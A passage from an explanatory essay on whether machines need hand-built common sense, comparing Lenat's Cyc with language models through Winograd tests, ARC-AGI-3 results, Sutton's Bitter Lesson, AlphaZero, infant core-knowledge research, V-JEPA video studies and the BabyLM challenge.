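Researchers wrote correct and incorrect explanations for the Winograd sentences and found that models that resolved the pronouns often could not pick the correct explanation. Kocijan and colleagues had assumed that a machine would need common sense to resolve these pronouns because people use it to do so. They later concluded that this was wrong, and saw little evidence that the models could reason with common sense consistently.

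This conclusion is also a problem for Lenat's premise. He had used the same kind of sentence to argue that a program could not read without common sense. Either the models learned common sense from text and used it to resolve the pronouns, or at least this part of reading does not require it. Resolving pronouns is only a small part of reading, and real understanding takes more, but the three-stage plan required only enough understanding to start learning from text, and the models started with none.

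### Everyday reasoning in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 the best models scored close to people on the older tests, so those tests had little left to measure. They also show little about how a model behaves beyond short questions with fixed answers. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) compared people and models on 4,407 statements. Scores for nearly all of them rose most when the comparison included only statements of fact or descriptions of physical reality. A person's or model's common sense score therefore depends heavily on which statements the test includes. The models included Claude 3 Haiku and LLaMA 2, which are now several generations old.

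Reporting bias also affects models that learn from captioned pictures. Someone captioning a photograph of a birthday party is unlikely to count the balloons or mention which child is to the left of the cake. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) says such omissions are why these models struggle with some kinds of reasoning that are basic for people. Larger models and more data did not solve the problem in its experiments, though the paper says the trend might change at a much larger scale, as it did for colors. Asking caption writers to include the relevant details showed promise. Like Lenat's approach, this pays people to state the obvious, but they can write in ordinary language and do not have to finish before the model starts learning.

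ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out what to do in unfamiliar interactive environments, which resemble simple video games without instructions. The test assumes only basic human prior knowledge, such as that the world contains distinct objects, so everyday facts about weddings or kettles don't help. People can solve all of the environments. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the best score by a leading model at the test's release in March 2026 was 0.50 percent. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported a score of 62.7 percent for that model, under the standard conditions the foundation uses to compare systems.

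The March score shows that a model can have a great deal of everyday knowledge and still fail to learn an unfamiliar game that people can master. This fits Hanson and Yudkowsky's dispute better than Lenat's diagnosis, because more everyday facts would hardly have helped. By September the weakness was much smaller. But neither score is strong evidence about learning from text alone, because the models of 2026 also learn from images, human feedback and practice on tasks. The gain may owe little to text. The older results of GPT-3 and PaLM are clearer evidence of what models can learn from it.

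A high average score can also fall short of the reliability people expect of an adult. If an assistant answers 98 percent of everyday questions correctly and its errors are independent, it has about a 36 percent chance (0.98^50) of answering 50 questions without a mistake. At 99.9 percent accuracy, the chance is about 95 percent. That improvement of less than two points would barely show on a chart of test scores, but it would let people mostly stop checking the assistant's answers.

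The kind of mistake matters too. Lenat and Marcus reported that ChatGPT said Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then claimed there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. It also gave wrong answers about whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe and whether a skateboard would work as well with wheels that are not round. Lenat and Marcus chose these examples because they were striking, and gave no error rate. Newer models may answer all three correctly. Still, people who score 92 percent on Winograd sentences probably make most of their errors through inattention or odd wording, and an attentive adult would almost never make the mistake about Romeo.

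Asking for the same fact in several wordings shows whether a model hasn't learned the fact or has learned it but uses it inconsistently. Suppose a model scores 90 percent on ten facts, each asked in ten wordings. It may have learned nine of the facts and get them right every time. Or it may have learned all ten but have a 90 percent chance of answering each wording correctly. If those errors are independent, it has only a 35 percent chance of getting all ten wordings of a given fact right. Adding the missing fact would correct the errors in the first case but not in the second, where the model has already learned every fact.

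This second problem was common in the large models of 2022. On the full set of colors, rewording the question raised GPT-3's score from 55.5 to 62.2 percent, and five solved examples raised PaLM's from 42.6 to 64.9 percent. The examples did not give PaLM the colors it was about to be asked for, so much of the knowledge must already have been in its weights. It is hard to judge from average scores how far later models have overcome this, because the scores can rise without the answers becoming equally consistent. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* said in 2025 that language models were still brittle and that greater resources were bringing only marginal improvement. The jump on ARC-AGI-3 a year later makes "marginal" hard to defend, but it does not refute the claim that models are brittle.

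### Joining a model to an explicit store

Lenat and Marcus proposed making language models more reliable by combining them with a system like Cyc, and described five ways to do it. They acknowledged that Cyc's knowledge was often too narrow and its English much worse than a chatbot's, and that chatbots were better at remembering than at reasoning.

- Cyc could check what the model writes and reject false statements.
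- It could generate millions or billions of everyday truths for training future models, and remove falsehoods from the rest of their training text.
- The model could translate English into CycL, which would give Cyc new assertions to check and store.
- Cyc could draw further conclusions from a conversation, for the model to put into good English.
- It could supply the reasons for an answer and the source of each fact.

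The second proposal addresses reporting bias. Lenat and Marcus pointed out that a search for whether people believe cats can breathe finds millions of pages on related questions, but none on that one, because nobody needs to write it. Cyc could derive the answer from general rules about animals and what people know about them. This proposal is also the easiest to test, since researchers could train two copies of a model, only one of them on Cyc's statements, and compare them. The gain might be small if models already infer such facts from indirect traces, as they did with colors.

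Most of the other proposals depend on translating English into CycL. In an early attempt, Cyc's staff had GPT-3 translate a question asking whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The result looked almost right at first glance, but it had the date touching the object and left out "you". Lenat and Marcus hoped that Cyc could repair such translations. Cyc can already put its own assertions into passable English, and they hoped to use the assertions and their English versions as examples to train a better translator.

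Older experiments suggest that translation is the main obstacle. Kocijan and colleagues describe a reasoning program from 2019 that solved 84.2 percent of Winograd sentences when people translated each sentence and supplied the background knowledge. When another program did the translating, it solved fewer than half. The result with human help supports Lenat's view that explicit reasoning works once the right knowledge is in place. But the need for translation explains why the program did not compete with language models, which need none. Today's models would surely translate better, so combining them with a reasoning program may now be more practical, although they also need such help less.

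Another early experiment trained the language model BERT with the help of ConceptNet, the network built from volunteers' sentences, and got 75.5 percent of the 273 Winograd sentences right. Two other groups used BERT with similar pronoun examples but without ConceptNet, and scored 71.1 and 75.1 percent. ConceptNet therefore added at most about four points. In the same year, RoBERTa gained about 15 more from better general training and the WinoGrande sentences. This was a single test of one store, and training on a store is not the same as reasoning from it, but the result gave researchers little reason to prefer a hybrid.

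Since 2023 the case for hybrids has rested mostly on argument. Lenat and Marcus presented their five proposals as opportunities and gave no test scores for a combined system. The closest example they described was a project with the Cleveland Clinic, in which statistics linked mutations to diseases and Cyc searched for a chain of causes that might explain each link. One chain led in about ten steps from a mutation to early osteoporosis and predicted slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could look for in the patients' records. Explicit reasoning can thus make a statistical guess testable, although these guesses did not come from a language model. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* agrees that language models need to be paired with a reasoning system, but objects that Cyc is proprietary and complex and proposes a different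 logic-based system.

The opposing view is that larger models with ordinary tools will be enough. The color tests support the claim about size, since the models that failed in 2021 and those that mostly succeeded in 2022 learned in broadly the same way. ARC-AGI-3 supports the claim about tools. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under standard conditions. On the same day, it scored 99.9 percent with software that OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in context, and that software contains no store of common sense.

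The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Lenat and Marcus themselves mentioned Google's chatbot Bard, which could run a web search to check its answers, and a link between ChatGPT and the calculating system WolframAlpha, which they considered similar in spirit to their own proposals. A model that calls a calculator or a database is already a kind of hybrid. The two sides still disagree about whether the explicit part has to contain common sense, or only the arithmetic, records and specialist rules that most need to be exact.

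The evidence so far favors larger models and tools on accuracy alone. An explicit store of knowledge has a stronger case where someone has to check the reasoning. A model can write out a plausible explanation, but it may not have reached the answer that way, whereas Cyc's record lists the assertions and steps it actually used. Those assertions can still be wrong, and Cyc cannot always produce a record in time. Its general theorem prover, which was meant to handle whatever the special engines could not, ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row. Lenat's team turned it off about ten years before he and Marcus wrote their paper, and the only difference they noticed was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

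## Whether people still supplied the starting knowledge

A defender of Lenat can accept that language models overtook Cyc and still argue that a version of his claim was right, because the models learned from text that people wrote. On this view, people did write down an enormous store of knowledge before anything like a general learner existed, but they wrote it in ordinary language and for their own reasons.

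### Text as the store

This defense confuses what a learner learns from with what it must know beforehand. Reading was the second stage of Lenat's plan, and the hand-built store of knowledge was supposed to make it possible. A language model begins that stage with random weights and no store. If the text it reads counts as the store, then a machine can learn by reading without having a store built first, which Lenat denied.

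Ordinary text also differs from the store of knowledge Lenat described. In 1989 he said the store should contain what a newspaper writer can safely assume the reader already knows, which a newspaper mostly leaves out. He also wanted explicit assertions written for a machine, whereas people wrote recipes, court reports and hotel reviews for other people.

The defense is stronger on the amount of human work involved. Meta trained Llama 2, a language model it released in 2023, on about 2 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If that is 1.5 trillion words, and people write 1,000 words an hour for 2,000 hours a year, the text took 750,000 person-years to write, about 375 times the labor that went into Cyc. Much of the web is copied text, so the real figure may be several times lower. Even so, language models depend on far more human writing than Lenat proposed to pay for.

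But a planner in 1984 who believed Lenat would have hired people to write assertions, while one who believed the revised version of the claim would have worked on learning methods and waited for computers to get cheaper and for people to put their writing online. The success of the second approach therefore does little to support Lenat's version.

### People who write and rate answers

After a language model has learned from text, its developers usually pay people to help train it further. This is closer to Lenat's plan, because people do the work deliberately to teach a machine. Some write good answers to sample prompts for the model to imitate. Others compare the model's own answers and mark the better ones. A second network learns to predict their choices, and the developers use its scores as rewards in further training.

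Two projects give an idea of the labor. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors, using written answers to about 13,000 prompts and rankings of answers to about 33,000. For Meta's model, *Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023) reports 27,540 written answers and more than 1.4 million comparisons. If a written answer takes half an hour and a comparison takes five minutes, the work on Llama 2 comes to about 65 person-years, or roughly 3 percent of Cyc's total.

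This is a lot of deliberate teaching, but it comes too late to supply the starting knowledge. GPT-3 could already resolve most Winograd sentences in 2020, two years before InstructGPT. The later training mainly teaches a model to use what it has already learned, for example to answer a question instead of writing more questions like it.

WinoGrande is a better example for Lenat's defenders. Paid workers wrote its sentences and RoBERTa then trained on them, which was a kind of hand entry in plain English, although RoBERTa had already learned from ordinary text. Companies have since paid doctors, lawyers and programmers for more specialized work, so projects from 2022 and 2023 are a poor guide to the labor behind a 2026 model. But companies value these experts for knowledge that most people lack, not for common sense.

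### Sutton's case against built-in knowledge

Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own knowledge of a subject into a program. This helps at first and is satisfying, he wrote, but progress then levels off, and a more general method that relies on large amounts of computation overtakes theirs.

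Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper. A researcher with a fixed amount of computing power can improve a program only by adding knowledge, but over a few decades much more computing power becomes available. Search and learning can use almost any amount of it, while a hand-built program gains much less. In a speech recognition competition that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, for example, some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, but statistical methods that did far more computation won. Sutton describes the same pattern in chess, Go and computer vision.

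Sutton also thought that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so people should build in only the methods for discovering them. Cyc is not among his examples, but it would fit, since the systems that overtook it relied on learning and computation. The examples are less convincing as evidence for a general law, because Sutton chose fields with clear measures of success and acknowledged that modern vision networks still have some built-in structure, such as convolution, which applies the same pattern detector across an image.

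Language models are an awkward case for Sutton's theory. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, the podcaster Patel said that people use the essay to justify ever larger language models. Sutton answered that these models do use massive computation, but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expected them to run out of text and lose to systems that learn from their own experience, which would make language models another example of the mistake the essay describes.

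Sutton's deeper objection was that text shows a model what people said in a situation, but a learner needs to find out what happens when it acts. He argued that a model that only predicts text has no goal, so nothing makes one reply right and another wrong. For the same reason, he denied that the model's knowledge could serve as a starting point for later learning. In his view, prior knowledge is a first guess about the truth, and a learner needs some way to check it.

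Patel replied that developers can add the goal afterwards. A model that has learned from text already gets some answers right, so they can train it further by rewarding those. If a random program would solve a problem once in a trillion attempts and a language model once in a hundred, a thousand attempts would give the model about ten successes to learn from and the random program almost certainly none. Patel pointed out that models trained with rewards had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

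Sutton thought mathematics was a special case, because a program can compute the consequences of its assumptions but has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world. He conceded that starting with human knowledge is not necessarily harmful, but said that in practice researchers get locked into it. Patel's reply is convincing for subjects in which a computer can check the answer, but it is less clear how far it extends to everyday life, where checking often means waiting to see what happens.

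The two also disagreed about how children learn. Patel thought they learn a lot by imitation, and cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on seal hunting in the Arctic, which is too complicated for anyone to work out alone. Sutton accepted the example but called such learning a small addition to the trial and error that people share with squirrels. Common sense includes both things a squirrel could learn by trial and error, such as that dropped nuts fall, and things a child learns from other people, such as what to bring to a birthday party.

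### AlphaZero

A learner that used no human examples would be the clearest counterexample to the claim that people must supply the starting knowledge, and DeepMind's AlphaZero comes close. Its developers gave it the rules of chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go, but no human games or advice on strategy. A separate copy learned each game by playing against itself, starting with random moves. A neural network estimated which moves were promising and who would win, and a search used these estimates to choose better moves. The network then improved by learning from the results.

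*A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play* (Silver and colleagues, 2018) reports that the chess version trained for nine hours on thousands of specialized chips, playing 44 million games. It then played a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, winning 155 games, losing 6, and drawing the rest.

Like AM and Eurisko, AlphaZero worked in subjects that a computer can simulate completely. The rules of chess determine what follows from every move and who has won, so AlphaZero needed no human knowledge of strategy. Nobody has such rules for everyday life. A complete set would have to cover what happens when someone drops a glass or insults a guest, and writing it would be a larger version of the job that Cyc's staff never finished.

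Without a simulator, the learner has to practice in the real world. At one minute per attempt, 44 million attempts would take about 84 years of nonstop practice, and many of them would cause damage. Everyday life also has no final score to learn from. AlphaZero therefore shows that a machine can learn without human examples when it has an exact simulation and a clear goal, but not that it could learn common sense the same way.

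### Raising a machine like a child

Children learn common sense in the real world, and Lenat's "100% Natural Approach" of 1989 was to have a machine do the same. Turing had proposed something similar in 1950, as an alternative to having sixty people write an adult mind by hand. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages. If so, people could program a machine to imitate it fairly easily, then teach the machine with rewards, punishments and instructions. He guessed that the teaching would take about as much work as bringing up a human child.

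Turing left open whether to make the child machine as simple as possible or give it a complete system of logical inference from the start. Lenat expected the natural approach to require much more than a notebook, because it had to include people's inborn instincts. But he thought both of his routes led to the same kind of schooling. Once a machine had human-scale common sense, people could give it a carefully graded series of readings, ask it questions, and offer a good metaphor when it got stuck.

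DARPA funded a version of each route in its Machine Common Sense program, announced in 2018. Some teams were to build systems that learn from experience, and to test them against what infants can do in their first 18 months. These teams concentrated on objects, places and agents, meaning people and other things that act with a purpose. Other teams were to build a store of common sense that could answer questions, using programs that read the web instead of people who write assertions. Language models came close to human scores on WinoGrande in 2021, while the program was still running.

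### What infants start with

The infant half of the program drew on the work of the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. She argues that people are born with, or develop very early, a few systems of "core knowledge" for dealing with objects, agents, numbers and places. For example, infants expect a solid object to keep existing when it is out of sight and not to pass through another one.

Much of the evidence comes from how long infants look at things. In a 1985 experiment by Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman, five-month-old infants watched a screen swing up and away from them like a drawbridge until it hid a box. The screen then either stopped when it reached the box or kept going through the space where the box should have been. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, as if they expected the hidden box to still be there.

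Critics replied that infants might look longer without being surprised, because the screen also moved farther in the impossible event and infants may like to watch movement. Experimenters try to prevent this by first showing infants the movement until they lose interest. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had argued that infants build their understanding of hidden objects gradually, by acting on things.

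Even if the infants were surprised, they may have learned what to expect. A five-month-old who is awake ten hours a day has had about 1,500 hours to learn. Newly hatched chicks have had far less time, so studies of them are better evidence that some animals are born with such expectations, but they do not show whether people are.

Spelke's theory, if correct, would help Lenat only a little, because a few principles about objects and agents are very different from millions of assertions.

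### Learning about objects from video

Researchers can test whether a machine needs built-in core knowledge by training it on video and then giving it the kind of test Spelke gave infants. V-JEPA, a neural network from Meta, learns by predicting hidden parts of ordinary videos. It predicts a more abstract description of those parts, which it has also learned, rather than individual pixels. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested it on pairs of nearly identical videos, one of them physically impossible. In one kind of pair, a ball rolls behind a screen, and in the impossible version it never comes out. They measured the network's "surprise" as the difference between its prediction and what came next, and counted its response as correct if the impossible video caused more surprise.

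| Network | Training video | Test | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---:|
| V-JEPA | About 2 million videos | IntPhys | 98% |
| V-JEPA | About 2 million videos | GRASP | 66% |
| V-JEPA | About 2 million videos | InfLevel | 62% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1.73 million hours | IntPhys 2 | 52% |
| V-JEPA trained on children's recordings | 472 hours | IntPhys 2 | 50% |

A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of video scored above the 50 percent expected from guessing on IntPhys. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a machine can understand physical events like these without anyone building in core knowledge. Their scores are somewhat generous because, for each kind of event, they chose the amount of preceding video that gave the best result. In a more detailed comparison, V-JEPA was no better than untrained networks at detecting some violations, such as impossible collisions.

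The last two rows come from a less encouraging study, *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025). Su and colleagues trained V-JEPA on SAYCam, a set of recordings from cameras that three young children wore on their heads for about two hours a week. They used a harder test with moving cameras and realistic shadows, on which people score 96 percent. No network scored far above chance, whether it was trained on the children's recordings or on thousands of times as much video from other sources. Su and colleagues suggest that children may learn physics partly by connecting their own movements with what they see, which recordings alone don't allow.

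A high score may also come from something other than the understanding it is supposed to measure. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) compared a network's surprise over the whole picture with its surprise at the exact place where the impossible event happened. For a V-JEPA network early in its training on children's recordings, the two measures gave different results on 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of these, the network was right only by the whole-picture measure, so its surprise came from somewhere else in the video.

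In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested more directly whether V-JEPA 2 keeps track of a hidden object. They hid a moving ball and checked whether the network's prediction for the hidden area was closer to a scene with the ball or without it. For one version of the network, the prediction was closer to the scene with the ball in 92 percent of cases at first, but in none about a quarter of a second later. When they also hid most of the surroundings, as in the network's original training, the prediction stayed closer to the scene with the ball for about a second. Yet this version scored 84.2 percent on IntPhys, which includes tests of hidden objects.

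The researchers could correct part of this with little effort. They wrote a program that generated simple scenes in which a ball enters a box and the box later opens. After 3,000 training steps on these scenes, the network's expectation that the ball would still be in the box rose from 5 to 100 percent. Its IntPhys score also rose, to 93.3 percent, but it rose just as much after training on scenes without boxes, so the score is a poor measure of whether a network has this expectation. The experiment suggests a modern form of hand entry, in which people choose a piece of common sense and teach it through examples instead of entering it as an assertion.

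A different design learned more from children's recordings. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network on pairs of frames less than half a second apart. The network was given all of the first frame but only a tenth of the second, and had to predict the rest. The first frame shows what things look like, so the visible pieces of the second mainly help the network work out what has moved. To find an object, a short program shifts one small patch of an image and uses the network to predict what else would move. Whatever moves with the patch belongs to the same object.

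The network learned from 868 hours of recordings from 34 children, or about three months of waking life. It scored close to 100 percent on most parts of a new test about a hand moving objects, such as by pushing one into another. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well, even when it was trained on the recordings only once and in order of the child's age. V-JEPA 2 did much worse when trained on the same children's recordings. The new test did not cover hidden objects, and it was fairly easy because the network was shown where the hand would end up and its prediction only had to be closer to the real outcome than the first frame was.

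Aw and colleagues place their design between Sutton's view and Spelke's. They call it "architectural nativism", meaning that the learning machinery is innate but knowledge of objects is learned. People wrote the learning method and the short programs that find objects or estimate distance, and the network learned the rest from recordings. Those programs contain some human understanding, such as the idea that the parts of an object move together. But there are only a few of them, and they control how the network uses what it has learned, without describing things like kettles or tables.

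### A child's words and a model's

Children and machines can be compared more directly on language. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, and fewer than 100 million by age 13. Llama 2 was trained on 1.5 trillion words, at least 15,000 times as many as a child hears by that age. Even at 7 million words a year, a child would need more than 200,000 years to hear that many.

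BabyLM is a yearly competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. In the first year, more than half the supplied text was speech, including film subtitles and adults talking to children. The winning models beat Llama 2 on the competition's tests, which mainly covered grammar and language understanding. So at least for those skills, much of the gap between children and language models must come from wasteful training.

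But the word limit understates how much training the models got, because teams could train them on the same text many times. Mueller, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, found that entries that used more computation generally did better. In the first year, many teams had trained their models in stages, for example from easy text to hard, but this mostly brought little or no improvement. That is weak evidence against Lenat's idea of graded readings, though he meant them for a system that already had common sense.

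Children also get information that a word count leaves out, because they can see and touch what people are talking about, and other people answer them. In 2024 the organizers let teams add pictures, but no entry beat the organizers' comparison models. Sight probably explains only part of the difference, because blind children learn language largely without trouble. In *BabyLM Turns 3*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) added a category in which a model learns from a teacher who adapts the lessons to it, much as Turing had imagined.

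The factor of 15,000 probably exaggerates how much more text a large model needs than a child does to learn common sense. A 13-year-old speaks one or two languages and knows little about tax law or organic chemistry, whereas the model's 1.5 trillion words cover many languages and both subjects. Nobody knows how many of those words it needed for common sense alone.

The gap in word counts is strong evidence that children learn more efficiently than today's language models, but it cannot show whether the reason is inborn knowledge, a better way of learning, or richer experience. Inborn knowledge is very unlikely to include much of what Cyc's staff wrote down, though. Teakettles, supermarkets and bank robberies are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, so children have to learn about them.
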